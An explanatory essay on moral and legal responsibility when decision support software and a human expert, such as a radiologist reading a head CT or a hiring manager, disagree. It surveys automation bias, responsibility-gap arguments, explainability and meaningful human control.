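# Who is accountable when a decision support system and a human expert disagree

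## Decision support, disagreement and the kinds of responsibility

A decision support system is software that recommends or scores options while a human makes the final decision. Hospitals use these systems to read scans and suggest treatments, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and public agencies to select claims to check. When the software's output differs from the expert's own answer, the expert has to decide what to do. If the decision turns out badly, the people affected may disagree about whom they can fairly hold accountable, and for what. Part of the difficulty is that moral philosophers, lawyers and engineers use the word "responsible" to mean several things.

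In a hypothetical case, a man of seventy comes to an emergency department after a fall. A radiologist reads the CT scan of his head as normal, but software then flags a possible bleed in the same images, a thin bright strip along the inside of the skull. Fresh blood looks bright on CT, but so do other things. The radiologist must sign the report as normal or change it. If she reports a bleed, the man stays in hospital, has another scan and stops taking his blood thinner; otherwise, he goes home.

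When the software and the radiologist disagree, either could be right. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* shows scans on which radiologists left out small bleeds that software had marked, including one in a patient who had fallen. On another of those scans, the software outlined only part of the bleed and gave the wrong type. Software also flags bleeds that do not exist. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* lists the look-alikes that a radiologist checked for when specialists found no blood where the software had marked some: calcium deposits in normal structures, hardened arteries, tumours, streaks from metal and blur from movement.

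"Disagreement" here means that the system's output differs from the answer the expert holds or prefers. It does not imply that the software believes anything.

### What the software does and what it leaves to the expert

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treat the expert and the software as two imperfect detectors, each with only some of the information about the true state of things. A useful system will sometimes disagree with the expert, because one that always matched the expert would be redundant. On their account, a bleed is also more probable after a reliable alarm, so a rational user should then need less visible evidence to diagnose one. How much less depends on how rare bleeds are and on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm.

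Decision support systems give experts different kinds of output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates one class of triage software that, under its *Product Classification*, flags urgent scans for review and passes on nothing else from its analysis. A radiologist using such software learns that something may be wrong and has to find it herself. Other products colour the suspicious area on the image. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch tool for chronic back pain that shows how likely a patient is to benefit from surgery, from a pain management programme or from neither. Probabilities like these can make it hard to tell whether the tool and the expert disagree at all. If the tool gives a 28% chance that surgery will help and the surgeon wants to operate, the two conflict only if someone has set the chance below which surgery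 is a mistake.

Some systems work without an expert, such as the product described in *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*, a 2022 article in the trade publication MedImaging International. The product issues finished reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities. No radiologist reads those X-rays, so none can disagree with the software.

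Between these extremes, the labels are less clear. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use to describe their services, classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data for the physician to interpret, augmentative software adds a new measure such as a risk score, and autonomous software draws its own conclusions. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, divides autonomous software into three levels. A Level I system recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must implement or reject. A Level II system gives the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action. A Level III system starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

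Software can be "autonomous" in the AMA's sense and still be decision support in the sense used here, as Level I software is. In practice, software is decision support if nothing happens to the patient until a physician decides. At the higher levels, the treatment goes ahead if the physician does nothing.

US device law defines decision support more narrowly. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), sets out four criteria that software must meet to count as decision support outside the agency's device rules. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation. The software in the head-scan case fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it counts as a medical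 device. It is still decision support in the ordinary sense, since the radiologist makes the final decision.

### Who answers first

The radiologist in the case had formed her own answer before the software produced one. Radiologists call software used this way a second reader. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, explains that with a concurrent reader, the expert can see the output while she interprets the images. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* adds a first-reader arrangement, in which the software picks out candidates from the images and the radiologist then diagnoses from those candidates.

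The order of reading affects what anyone can later find out. With a second reader, the radiologist gives an independent answer first, and if the hospital stores it, an investigator can see whether she changed her mind after the flag. With a concurrent reader, she may never have formed an independent answer. If she sees the flag first and reports a bleed, she may have found the strip convincing, or she may have had a doubt that faded once she saw the coloured area. The file would show agreement in both cases. Some disagreements therefore leave no trace, and even the radiologist may be unable to say whether she gave up a view of her own.

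### The four outcomes

When the two answers differ, the expert can yield by adopting the system's answer or override it by keeping her own. Either choice can prove right or wrong, and the consequences for the patient depend on which answer was the system's and which was the expert's.

| Outcome | The radiologist reads "normal", the system flags a bleed | The radiologist sees a bleed, the system flags nothing |
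|---|---|---|
| Yield and be right | She catches a bleed she had missed | She withdraws a false alarm |
| Yield and be wrong | She reports a bleed that is not there | She drops a bleed she had found |
| Override and be right | She spares the patient needless treatment | She reports a bleed the software missed |
| Override and be wrong | She misses a bleed the software had marked | She reports a bleed that is not there |

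On a yes-or-no question like this one, exactly one answer is correct, so an expert who wrongly yields gives up her own correct answer, and an expert who wrongly overrides rejects the software's correct answer. With more options, such as five possible causes of a headache, both the expert and the software can be wrong, and the choice between yielding and overriding no longer determines whether the patient is harmed.

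Someone must also establish the correct answer. In the head-scan study mentioned above, the researchers sent the scans on which the report and the software differed to neuroradiologists who knew neither answer. Hospitals can rarely do this. They usually learn the correct answer from what happens to the patient, and by then everyone involved knows the outcome.

People contest accountability mainly in the two outcomes where the final decision is wrong, partly because those are the ones in which it does harm. A radiologist who ignores the software's flag without looking and happens to be right has still done her job badly, but no injured patient asks her why. The other reason is that in both wrong outcomes a correct answer was available and the expert chose against it. If she overrode the software, the patient can point to its warning, and she can reply that it raises many false flags. If she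 yielded to it, he can point to her own first reading, and she can reply that the software was supposed to catch what she misses.

The natural comparison is a case in which the radiologist and the software agree on a wrong answer. In that case, the man has a bleed, the radiologist reads the scan as normal, and the software flags nothing. He goes home and suffers the same harm as if she had overridden a correct flag, but she had no warning to reject. If people judge her more harshly when there was a flag, the disagreement accounts for the difference, because the injury and her report are the same in both cases.

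### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose she overrides the flag, the man goes home, and the bleed grows and disables him. Calling her responsible could mean at least five things. Philosophers have made longer lists. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, for example, separates six concepts and traces several common disputes about responsibility to how those concepts relate.

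*Causal responsibility* is a person's or system's share in bringing about a result. The radiologist has some, since a different report would have kept the man in hospital. The emergency doctor who discharged him and the blood thinner also have some. Causal responsibility implies no judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from moral responsibility for that reason. In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, the ethicist Giubilini (2025) adopts the view, from earlier work on humans and machines, that it is also the only kind of responsibility a mere tool can bear.

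*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that comes with a position. Before the man fell, the radiologist already had a duty to read the scan carefully and report what it showed. Douer and Meyer stress that assigning someone a role does not determine how much that person contributes to the result. Even if a hospital names her the final decision-maker on every scan, her own judgement may have little effect on the reports.

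*Blameworthiness* means deserving moral blame for what one did or failed to do. Two radiologists might both override the flag and miss the bleed. One enlarges the bright strip, compares it with last year's scan and concludes that it is calcium. The other dismisses the flag without opening it because her shift is ending. Their reports and the harm to their patients are identical, but the second radiologist shows too little concern for her patient and deserves blame in a way that the first may not.

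*Accountability* means having to explain a decision to others and face the consequences. A person can be accountable without being to blame. Giubilini illustrates this with an old philosophical example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It is still fitting for the driver to apologise to the family and explain how he was driving. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes no explanation, according to the account Giubilini draws on from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Both people caused harm, but only the driver had an obligation to guard against the kind of harm he caused.

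A doctor is in the same position as the driver, because her professional obligations include preventing harm to patients. Giubilini gives the example of a doctor who misses an early cancer. She may or may not be blameworthy, negligent or legally liable, but she has to explain why the patient came to harm. The careful radiologist is accountable in the same way. She owes her patient an explanation of the bright strip and the calcium, and if it is a good one, she may face nothing further. Some philosophers reserve "answerability" for the duty to explain and "accountability" for exposure to sanctions, but here "accountability" covers both.

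*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Whether the radiologist is liable depends on the standards that courts apply, which may not match a moral judgment of the case. Giubilini notes that a doctor can face any combination of blame, professional sanction and legal liability.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame or praise appropriate. The control condition requires that the person could influence the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what mattered to the decision.

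The radiologist seems to meet the control condition easily, since she decides what to write in the report. But control comes in degrees, and she has less of it if she has only ten seconds for each scan because of the queue, or if the hospital disciplines staff who depart from the software.

The knowledge required for responsibility is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks her arm. John seems to deserve blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he could have done otherwise. If he took the button for a light switch, he lacked the first kind of awareness. The radiologist would have to be aware that she is clearing a scan with an open flag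 on it, that a missed bleed would injure the patient, that the flagged bleed might be real, and that she could ask a colleague or order another scan. Philosophers dispute some of the details, including whether awareness of alternatives is necessary.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread or walked past a sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him for not knowing, and therefore for the fall. The same goes for a radiologist who skipped the training on which look-alikes the software mistakes for blood. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can be blamed when she knows the relevant facts but does not have them in mind. Someone who forgets a baby's allergy and feeds the baby the wrong food seems blameworthy, and many philosophers conclude that dormant knowledge can be enough for blame. Others require that the person was consciously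 aware of the relevant facts when she acted. On that stricter view, a tired radiologist who knew that thin bleeds are easy to miss, but did not think of it at the time, has at least a partial excuse.

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose the radiologist defers to the flag and is wrong, and the man stops his blood thinner and has a stroke. She could not inspect how the software reached its output, and she had good reason to think it more accurate than she was. The developers could not have foreseen this particular error, and the software cannot deserve blame. If all these claims are true, nobody is to blame for a serious harm, even though it occurred in a setting full of professional duties. The broken vase leaves no such gap, because it does not seem that anyone should be responsible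 for it. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps occur when a human makes the final decision.

Douer and Meyer use the term in a second sense, which can cause confusion. They apply it to the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between a human and a system. Solving this measurement problem would not by itself determine who is to blame.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. Faruq and Deoras distinguish two errors that it produces. In an error of commission, the user follows incorrect advice, as when the radiologist changes a correct report because of a false flag. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because nothing prompted her to, as when the software flags nothing and the radiologist misses a bleed she would have caught on her own. Errors of commission appear among the cases where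 the radiologist wrongly yielded to the software. An error of omission usually looks like agreement on a wrong answer, so a hospital that reviewed only its recorded disagreements would miss it. The two officials add that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user lacks time to consider other information. This matters for possible bleeds in the head, which are urgent almost by definition.

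Automation bias describes how a person reached an answer, so a radiologist can show it even when she is right, if she accepted a correct flag without looking. Wrongly deferring to the system doesn't prove the bias, since she may have studied the strip closely and found the flag persuasive. Haselager and colleagues warn that at the extreme the human gives formal "stamps of approval" without real reflection. Such a person still holds the role and has the power to refuse. Whether she deserves blame for a particular error then depends largely on the knowledge condition, and on whether she had the time and the means to find out that the output was wrong.

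## Philosophical arguments on whether a gap exists when a human decides

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn while in use. He was mainly worried about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. With decision support, a person sees the output and then decides, and philosophers disagree about how much of Matthias's argument still applies.

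### Matthias's argument

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines undermine this practice. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control it.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough.
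3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Society will not give up such machines.
6. So some harms will occur for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias adds that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap. Some papers, including *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, dispute the fourth step, but most writers on decision support accept it. A tool has no values that its errors could express, and it can't feel shame or suffer punishment.

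One of Matthias's examples, which Giubilini retells, is a system for diagnosing lung cancer. Its designers want it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it raises more false alarms. A healthy person who gets a false alarm may face large bills, months of worry and side effects from unnecessary treatment. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for this. The example is weaker than he needs, though, because whoever tuned the system to favour false alarms knew that some healthy people would suffer, even without knowing which ones. That person is responsible for the policy, but it remains open whether anyone is responsible for the particular error.

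A radiologist who uses a decision support system sees its flag before she signs the report, so she doesn't have to predict it, and she can reject it. This gives her control over the decision, within the limits that her workload and her employer set. But she can't see how the software reached its output, and she can't tell whether this output is one of its errors. An argument that decision support creates a responsibility gap therefore has to rest on the knowledge condition for responsibility.

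Whether the software keeps learning also matters less, because software that never changes after its release can still surprise everyone who works with it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that even a reliable, thoroughly tested system may go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way.

### Four gaps and two wrong decisions

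In 2021 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that there are at least four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and that Matthias had found only one of them. Two versions of the head-scan case can serve as a test. In one, the radiologist correctly reads the scan as normal but defers to the system's false flag for a bleed, and the man has a stroke after stopping his blood thinner. In the other, she overrides a correct flag, and the bleed disables him.

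A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm that a system helped cause. A radiologist who wrongly yields to the software can leave such a gap if she studied the bright strip and had good evidence that the software finds bleeds better than she does. When she wrongly overrides a correct answer from the software, no machine error contributes to the harm. Matthias's argument concerns harms from unpredictable machines, so it does not apply to this case. There may again be nobody to blame if she was careful, but that was already true of careful misreadings before hospitals had such software.

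In this scheme, moral accountability is a person's ability to explain her conduct to the people it affects. If the radiologist wrongly overrides the software, she can tell the patient why she took the strip for calcium. If she wrongly defers to it, she can tell him why she trusted it in general, but she can say little about his scan. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, compares a person who defers in this way to a messenger delivering the system's verdict.

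Public accountability is the corresponding duty of officials and institutions to the public, and it matters most in public administration. Suppose a caseworker stops someone's benefit because a program marked the claim as suspicious, even though she thought it was sound. The agency then also owes an explanation, but may be unable to give one if the supplier keeps the workings of the program secret. If she had overridden the program and paid a fraudulent claim, the agency could at least cite her reasons, if she had written them down.

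Active responsibility covers the duties people have before anything goes wrong. A gap exists when those who design, run or use a system don't know these duties or can't carry them out. This gap can lead a person to accept the system's output when it is wrong or override it when it is right. A radiologist may accept a false flag on a patch of calcium because nobody taught her that the software mistakes calcium for blood. Or she may dismiss a correct flag for a bleed because the hospital chose a setting that produces so many false flags that she has stopped opening them. A hospital can close this gap before either error occurs.

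On this test, a culpability gap is more likely when an expert wrongly yields to the system than when she wrongly overrides it. Baum and colleagues would reject that difference, because they hold that an expert who can't see the system's reasons may escape responsibility whichever way she decides.

### Deciding without the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues use "accountability" to mean blameworthiness. They want a human to make the final decision because the makers and buyers of software are often poor candidates for blame. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to single anyone out, and often none of them could have foreseen a particular bad output. Even the best possible system may fail in rare cases through no fault of its developers. A person who sees each recommendation and can reject it is a better candidate for blame, but she must also meet the knowledge condition.

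In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling an important post, and April, a Black woman, applies for it. In the first version, Herbert's software is biased against Black women and therefore recommends rejecting April. A trustworthy body has accredited the software, so Herbert has good reason to think it is free of such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

Whether Herbert is responsible depends on how one describes what he did. Like someone who starts a treadmill by pressing what he thinks is a light switch, Herbert knows only part of what he is doing. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection. April cannot blame him for not knowing, because he was entitled to trust the accreditation.

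In the second version, Herbert disagrees with the software. He has read the ten best applications and put April among his top three because she has good grades from Yale, more relevant experience than most, a foreign language and work experience abroad. These are good reasons, but weak enough that a contrary recommendation could reasonably make him doubt them. The software leaves her off its list of three and gives no explanation.

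The software may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected something that Herbert missed, for instance that applicants with this set of strengths tend to leave soon for better jobs. He can't tell these possibilities apart, so he can't weigh the software's reasons against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrides it. He can't steer the decision towards any goal. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring the wrong person, he wouldn't know which choice to make. He therefore isn't directly responsible for the decision.

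They argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who puts a human in charge of an opaque system. If the human and the system agree, or the human's own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation adds nothing. If they disagree and her reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation undermines the responsibility she was there to bear.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as "arbitrary". In a footnote, the four philosophers concede that a person can sometimes decide by comparing her own track record with the system's. But they reply that the two records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish in hiring because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done. This reply works better for Herbert than for the radiologist, since specialists can re-read a batch of head scans and count how often she and the software were wrong. If the software is right in four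 out of five of their disagreements on scans like this one, she has a non-arbitrary reason to yield, even though she can't see why it flagged the strip.

The argument also leaves out the fact that Herbert knows he can't tell who is right. People often blame someone who knowingly takes a serious risk with another person's welfare, even if she couldn't have known how it would turn out. The radiologist knows that an open flag might mean a bleed, and she can order a second scan or call a colleague, whereas Herbert has only two choices in his story. If she signs the report without doing either, what she doesn't know about the software isn't much of an excuse. When she should take these steps depends on how experts should handle disagreement in general.

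So Baum and colleagues have shown only that an expert may escape blame if her own reasons are inconclusive, the track records don't help, and she has no practical way to find out more. This is a narrower conclusion than their dilemma suggests.

### Explanations that give reasons

As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose software that gives its reasons, as a human adviser would. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are whatever someone acted on, true or not. A person who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason that is not a normative one. An explanation should give the system's motivating reasons, because those reveal mistakes. For software, a motivating reason is information that helped to determine the output, so the proposal doesn't require the software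 to be aware of anything.

With such an explanation, Herbert could find out what he and the software disagree about. In a disagreement of fact, they have different information. For example, he may believe that April has more experience than the other applicants when she has less, which he can check. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same information but use it differently. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software therefore discounts April's degree and also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, counts it in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. Once he sees how the software treated the bribe, he can change his mind or keep his view, and he is responsible either way.

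The explanation therefore has to state which information counted for or against the recommendation, how strongly it counted, and which information weakened or cancelled the rest. A statement that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale is less useful, because it doesn't show whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the value of her degree. Herbert may accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

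The radiologist would benefit in the same way. If the system flagged the strip only because it is bright, she can answer that calcium is bright too. If the system flagged it because the strip has grown since last year's scan, she should look again.

It is unclear whether software can supply such reasons. Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason, or only reasons too complex for people to grasp. They hope to build a simpler model that gives roughly the same answers as the original for similar cases, and to find the reasons in the simpler model. Existing methods of this type can expose some errors. For example, if they show that a program labeled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it, the user knows that something is wrong.

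But the simpler model is a different model, so its explanation may not reflect how the original system produced the output. Kozlovski raises this worry about explanation methods in general, including those in which a language model describes its own reasoning. A further problem with images is that many systems provide explanations by highlighting the part of the picture that mattered most, which shows the radiologist where to look but not why the software classified the strip as blood rather than calcium.

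Other philosophers doubt that experts need explanations. Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that doctors can use opaque systems accountably without access to the systems' reasons. It also warns that restricting a model's complexity to make it understandable may make it less accurate, which in medicine harms patients.

### How explanations can move blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, accept that responsible use of these systems requires explanations, but they expect the explanations a system produces after a decision to lead people to blame the wrong parties.

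One worry is that people will blame the software and overlook its designers. On one philosophical account, blame is a response to the reasons behind what someone did. A program that lists reasons may seem to act on them, and so seem like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable, and people tend to assign more blame to whoever seems able to have prevented the harm.

The second worry is about the people a decision affects, such as applicants for jobs and loans. Lima and colleagues call these people "patients" in any field. An explanation can make it seem that they understand the system and could have obtained a different result, when often they couldn't. If a bank's program refuses a woman a loan and the stated reason is that she has too little collateral, she learns nothing she can act on, yet the refusal now looks partly like her own doing. Designers choose what an explanation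 contains, and they could use that choice to play down their own part in the result.

Lima and colleagues say much less about users such as Herbert and the radiologist. They note that users are close to the harmful decision and may take on responsibility that belongs to the designers, but they leave the matter to later research. The objection still extends easily to users. Suppose the radiologist defers to an explanation that is plausible but false. She can look blameworthy to an outsider because she appears to have had everything she needed to spot the error, although the explanation left her no better able to spot it than before. How institutions come to blame the wrong person is partly a legal question.

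The objection is a prediction about how people will react. Its evidence comes mostly from studies in which people blamed automated systems whether or not the systems gave explanations, so it doesn't establish that explanations add to the blame. The objection also doesn't contradict Baum and colleagues, because they ask who deserves blame, while Lima and colleagues ask whom people will blame. Together the two papers suggest that an explanation used as a remedy should be faithful to how the system reached its output. Lima and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they recommend models that people can understand from the start over explanations added afterwards.

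### Tracking and tracing

Another approach starts from "meaningful human control". The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a person who formally supervises a very fast machine may have no real influence over it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven developed the phrase into a theory by adapting an account of moral responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible if she can recognise and respond to reasons and if the way she reached her decision is her own.

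Their theory has two conditions. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The "system" includes the people and institutions around the software. In the head-scan case, it covers the radiologist, the hospital that chose the software's settings and the procedure for getting a second opinion.

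The two conditions can fail separately. If the hospital routinely stops the blood thinner of every flagged patient, whatever the patient's risk of a stroke, it ignores a relevant reason and fails tracking, even if everyone involved understands the software perfectly. Tracing fails if the routine is sensible but nobody on duty, including the night radiologist, knows how often the software is wrong about thin strips. Kozlovski stresses that an organisation can't satisfy tracing just by naming someone as responsible. His example is the test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. A driver in that seat satisfies tracing only if she has the right training and the car is built so that she can intervene.

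On this theory, a gap is a design defect that people can prevent. Explanations may help, but Santoni de Sio regards them as neither necessary nor sufficient. In a 2021 paper, he and Mecacci criticise three attitudes to the problem. The first is that the gap is new and intractable, which is close to Matthias's conclusion. The second is that it is a false problem, and the third is that a single technical or legal fix will remove it.

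### When reasons cannot be ranked

Kozlovski objects that tracking and tracing, as well as the explanations that Baum and colleagues want, all assume that someone can weigh the relevant reasons and arrive at the best option. He argues that there is often no best option.

Kozlovski draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Both are good choices and neither need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, as if tossing a coin would settle the matter. The reasons make both options acceptable but don't determine which to choose. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. More data or computing power won't remove it, because there is no hidden ranking to discover.

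Kozlovski's medical example is a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when there were good reasons to choose either. When the doctor asks why, the system gives A's age as the reason. Age counts in A's favour, but it doesn't explain why A came before B, who had other things in his favour. If the doctor follows the recommendation, she has no adequate answer for B's family. Baum and colleagues would have the system state how strongly each reason counted, but Kozlovski replies that the numbers may be artificial. Weighing age against the number of dependent children to two decimal places assumes a common scale that may not exist.

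He grants that an explanation may still be enough to settle blame, since that mainly requires ruling out clearly bad reasons such as April's race. An explanation does less for someone who has to justify the choice or who wants the decision to be her own. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) takes up this last point, arguing that decision support makes it hard to say whose value judgements a decision reflects, and that this can happen even when the software only describes the facts. A surgeon whose tool reports a 28% chance of success may be relying on someone else's view of what counts as success.

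How much underdetermination matters depends on the kind of disagreement. The question of whether the bright strip is blood has a correct answer, so the radiologist and the software cannot both be right if they disagree. There may be no correct answer about whether a frail man with a tiny bleed should stop his blood thinner. If the doctor and the system disagree about that and the man is harmed, it may be that neither chose wrongly. If there was no better answer, nobody can blame the doctor just for departing from it.

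Kozlovski discusses several responses and endorses none of them. Designers could stop a system from making recommendations when the reasons don't settle the choice, but if such cases are common, it would often give no recommendation. They could instead build in a rule for these cases, but the doctor would then need to know what trade-offs the rule involves. Or the decision-maker could commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason for it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. This suits a person choosing a career better than a doctor choosing between two patients.

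### Denials of the gap

Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. Giubilini reports two of his arguments. The first is that people who use AI contribute causally to the result, which makes them suitable people to hold to account. If the system is opaque, they should consider this when deciding whether to use it. The second is that human judgement is opaque too. A doctor may act on a bias she doesn't know she has, and doctors often can't say how they reached a decision or why a routine treatment works, yet we still hold them responsible. Tigard thus rejects Matthias's first premise, that we can hold a person responsible for the results of a process only if she can predict and control it.

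Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, report a comparison Tigard uses with pet owners, who are commonly responsible for the damage their animals do, although they have no direct control over the animal and couldn't have foreseen the harm. The comparison supports accountability and liability but not blame, because a careful owner is in the same position as the lorry driver. Matthias could accept the point about pets and still say that nobody is to blame.

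The comparison with human opacity is stronger, but it is limited because a colleague can help the radiologist settle a disagreement even if his inner workings are as hidden as the software's. She can ask him what he sees. His answer may not reveal everything that influenced him, but she can check it against the scan, and he can respond to her doubts. Software that only draws a coloured outline gives her no explanation to check and cannot respond to her doubts.

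Giubilini takes neither side and asks what each must assume about doctors. Those who deny the gap must think of a doctor's responsibility as accountability, so she owes an explanation. She may have a good one, for instance that she relied on a tool more accurate than she was. Those who affirm the gap must name a duty she fails to fulfil when she defers to such a tool. Perhaps she owes each patient a minimum standard of diagnosis, or more of her time. If so, the failure may lie with whoever funds and organises the service.

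Doctors are accountable whether they defer to a decision support tool or override it, but they have different things to answer for. Only a doctor who deferred can give the explanation that Giubilini imagines. If a doctor overrode the same tool and was wrong, the patient will first point out that the tool is more accurate.

Peter Königs raises another doubt, that those who believe in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when they occur or why anyone should worry about them. Baum and colleagues give two reasons to worry. One is that Herbert will take more care if he can fairly expect blame for a bad decision. The other is about justice. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, she is morally in the same position as Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. That seems wrong, because many people had a hand in the system that harmed April. The first reason has limited force in medicine,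 where doctors have other motives to be careful, including their licences and concern for patients. The second is harder to dismiss, but Baum and colleagues admit it is open to debate whether April needs someone to blame or only someone who will explain the decision and express regret.

Bleher and Braun take a middle position. They study a "digital tumour board", software that scores treatment options for breast cancer, and find that many people might be responsible when a recommendation does harm, including the developers, the hospital and the treating physician. They call this a diffusion of responsibility. It leaves a gap only if nobody manages it, for example if each person assumes that another will act. Some philosophers go further and hold that too many people are responsible for such harms, so there is never a gap. On either view, Matthias's mistake is to conclude that nobody is responsible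 because no single person had full control.

Part of the dispute is about the concept of a responsibility gap itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. Tigard's disagreement with Baum and colleagues partly supports this. Tigard largely defends the claim that users must answer for what they do, while Baum and colleagues largely defend the claim that users may not deserve blame. Both claims could be true of a careful radiologist who wrongly yields to the system.

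### Taking on responsibility

Other philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame, but argue that a person can still take on a responsibility she did not already have.

Maximilian Kiener thinks a person can make herself answerable for a harm by declaring that she is, before or after it happens. She then owes the victim an explanation but doesn't become blameworthy. Kiener compares this to consent, by which a person makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong her. Champagne and Tonkens, whom Lima and colleagues discuss, had earlier proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do. Kiener rejects their version because that person would also accept blame and punishment.

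Trystan Goetze argues that designers are morally entangled with the systems they make, much as parents are with what their children do, and that they ought to take responsibility for the harms those systems cause even when they are not at fault. Kiener treats taking responsibility as something people have the power to do, whereas Goetze considers it a duty for designers.

Nyholm, Lang and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argued in 2023 that opaque medical systems create responsibility gaps, and that these cause serious moral problems if people ignore them. They think it is acceptable for hospitals to use such systems if everyone with a stake in them shares the task of filling the gaps. They also argue that a doctor cannot settle the matter by saying she used the most accurate tool available and so met the standard of care, because whether that standard is good enough is the point in dispute.

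All these writers reject Matthias's claim that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap, or at least his assumption that people are stuck with it. Under their proposals, someone would explain to the man who had the stroke what happened, apologise and perhaps pay for his care. But neither he nor April would have anyone who deserved their resentment, because nobody can become guilty of a past act by volunteering to take responsibility for it.

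The proposals also depend on who volunteers to accept responsibility. A software company that accepts responsibility for its product's errors does so by choice and can usually afford the cost, but a junior radiologist whose contract says she accepts responsibility for every report she signs has much less choice. The company's promise also doesn't cover cases in which the product was right, so a patient harmed because a radiologist wrongly overrode it would still have to seek redress from the radiologist or the hospital.

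## What an expert owes when the system disagrees

A radiologist who clears a scan that the system has flagged has to explain herself if the patient comes to harm. Whether her explanation is good depends on what she should have done about the flag. Philosophers of medicine have considered three general policies: yield to the system, keep to one's own judgement, or ask another physician. If she had a duty to yield, she needs an excuse for any override. If she only had a duty to consult a colleague, and she did so, then she did what was required of her even if she was wrong about the scan.

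### Yielding to a better source

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch give a simple argument for deferring to the system. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is right more often. If a system outperforms the specialist in the same ways, she should defer to it for the same reason.

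Bjerring and Busch claim that physicians would have a duty to follow a future system that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any practitioner, but only if everything else is equal. They mention two possible excuses for not following it: a physician may have practical know-how that nobody can put into software, and patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted care. They also think the duty conflicts with patients' informed participation in decisions, because a physician who follows a system she can't understand can't discuss its reasons with the patient. They don't resolve this conflict.

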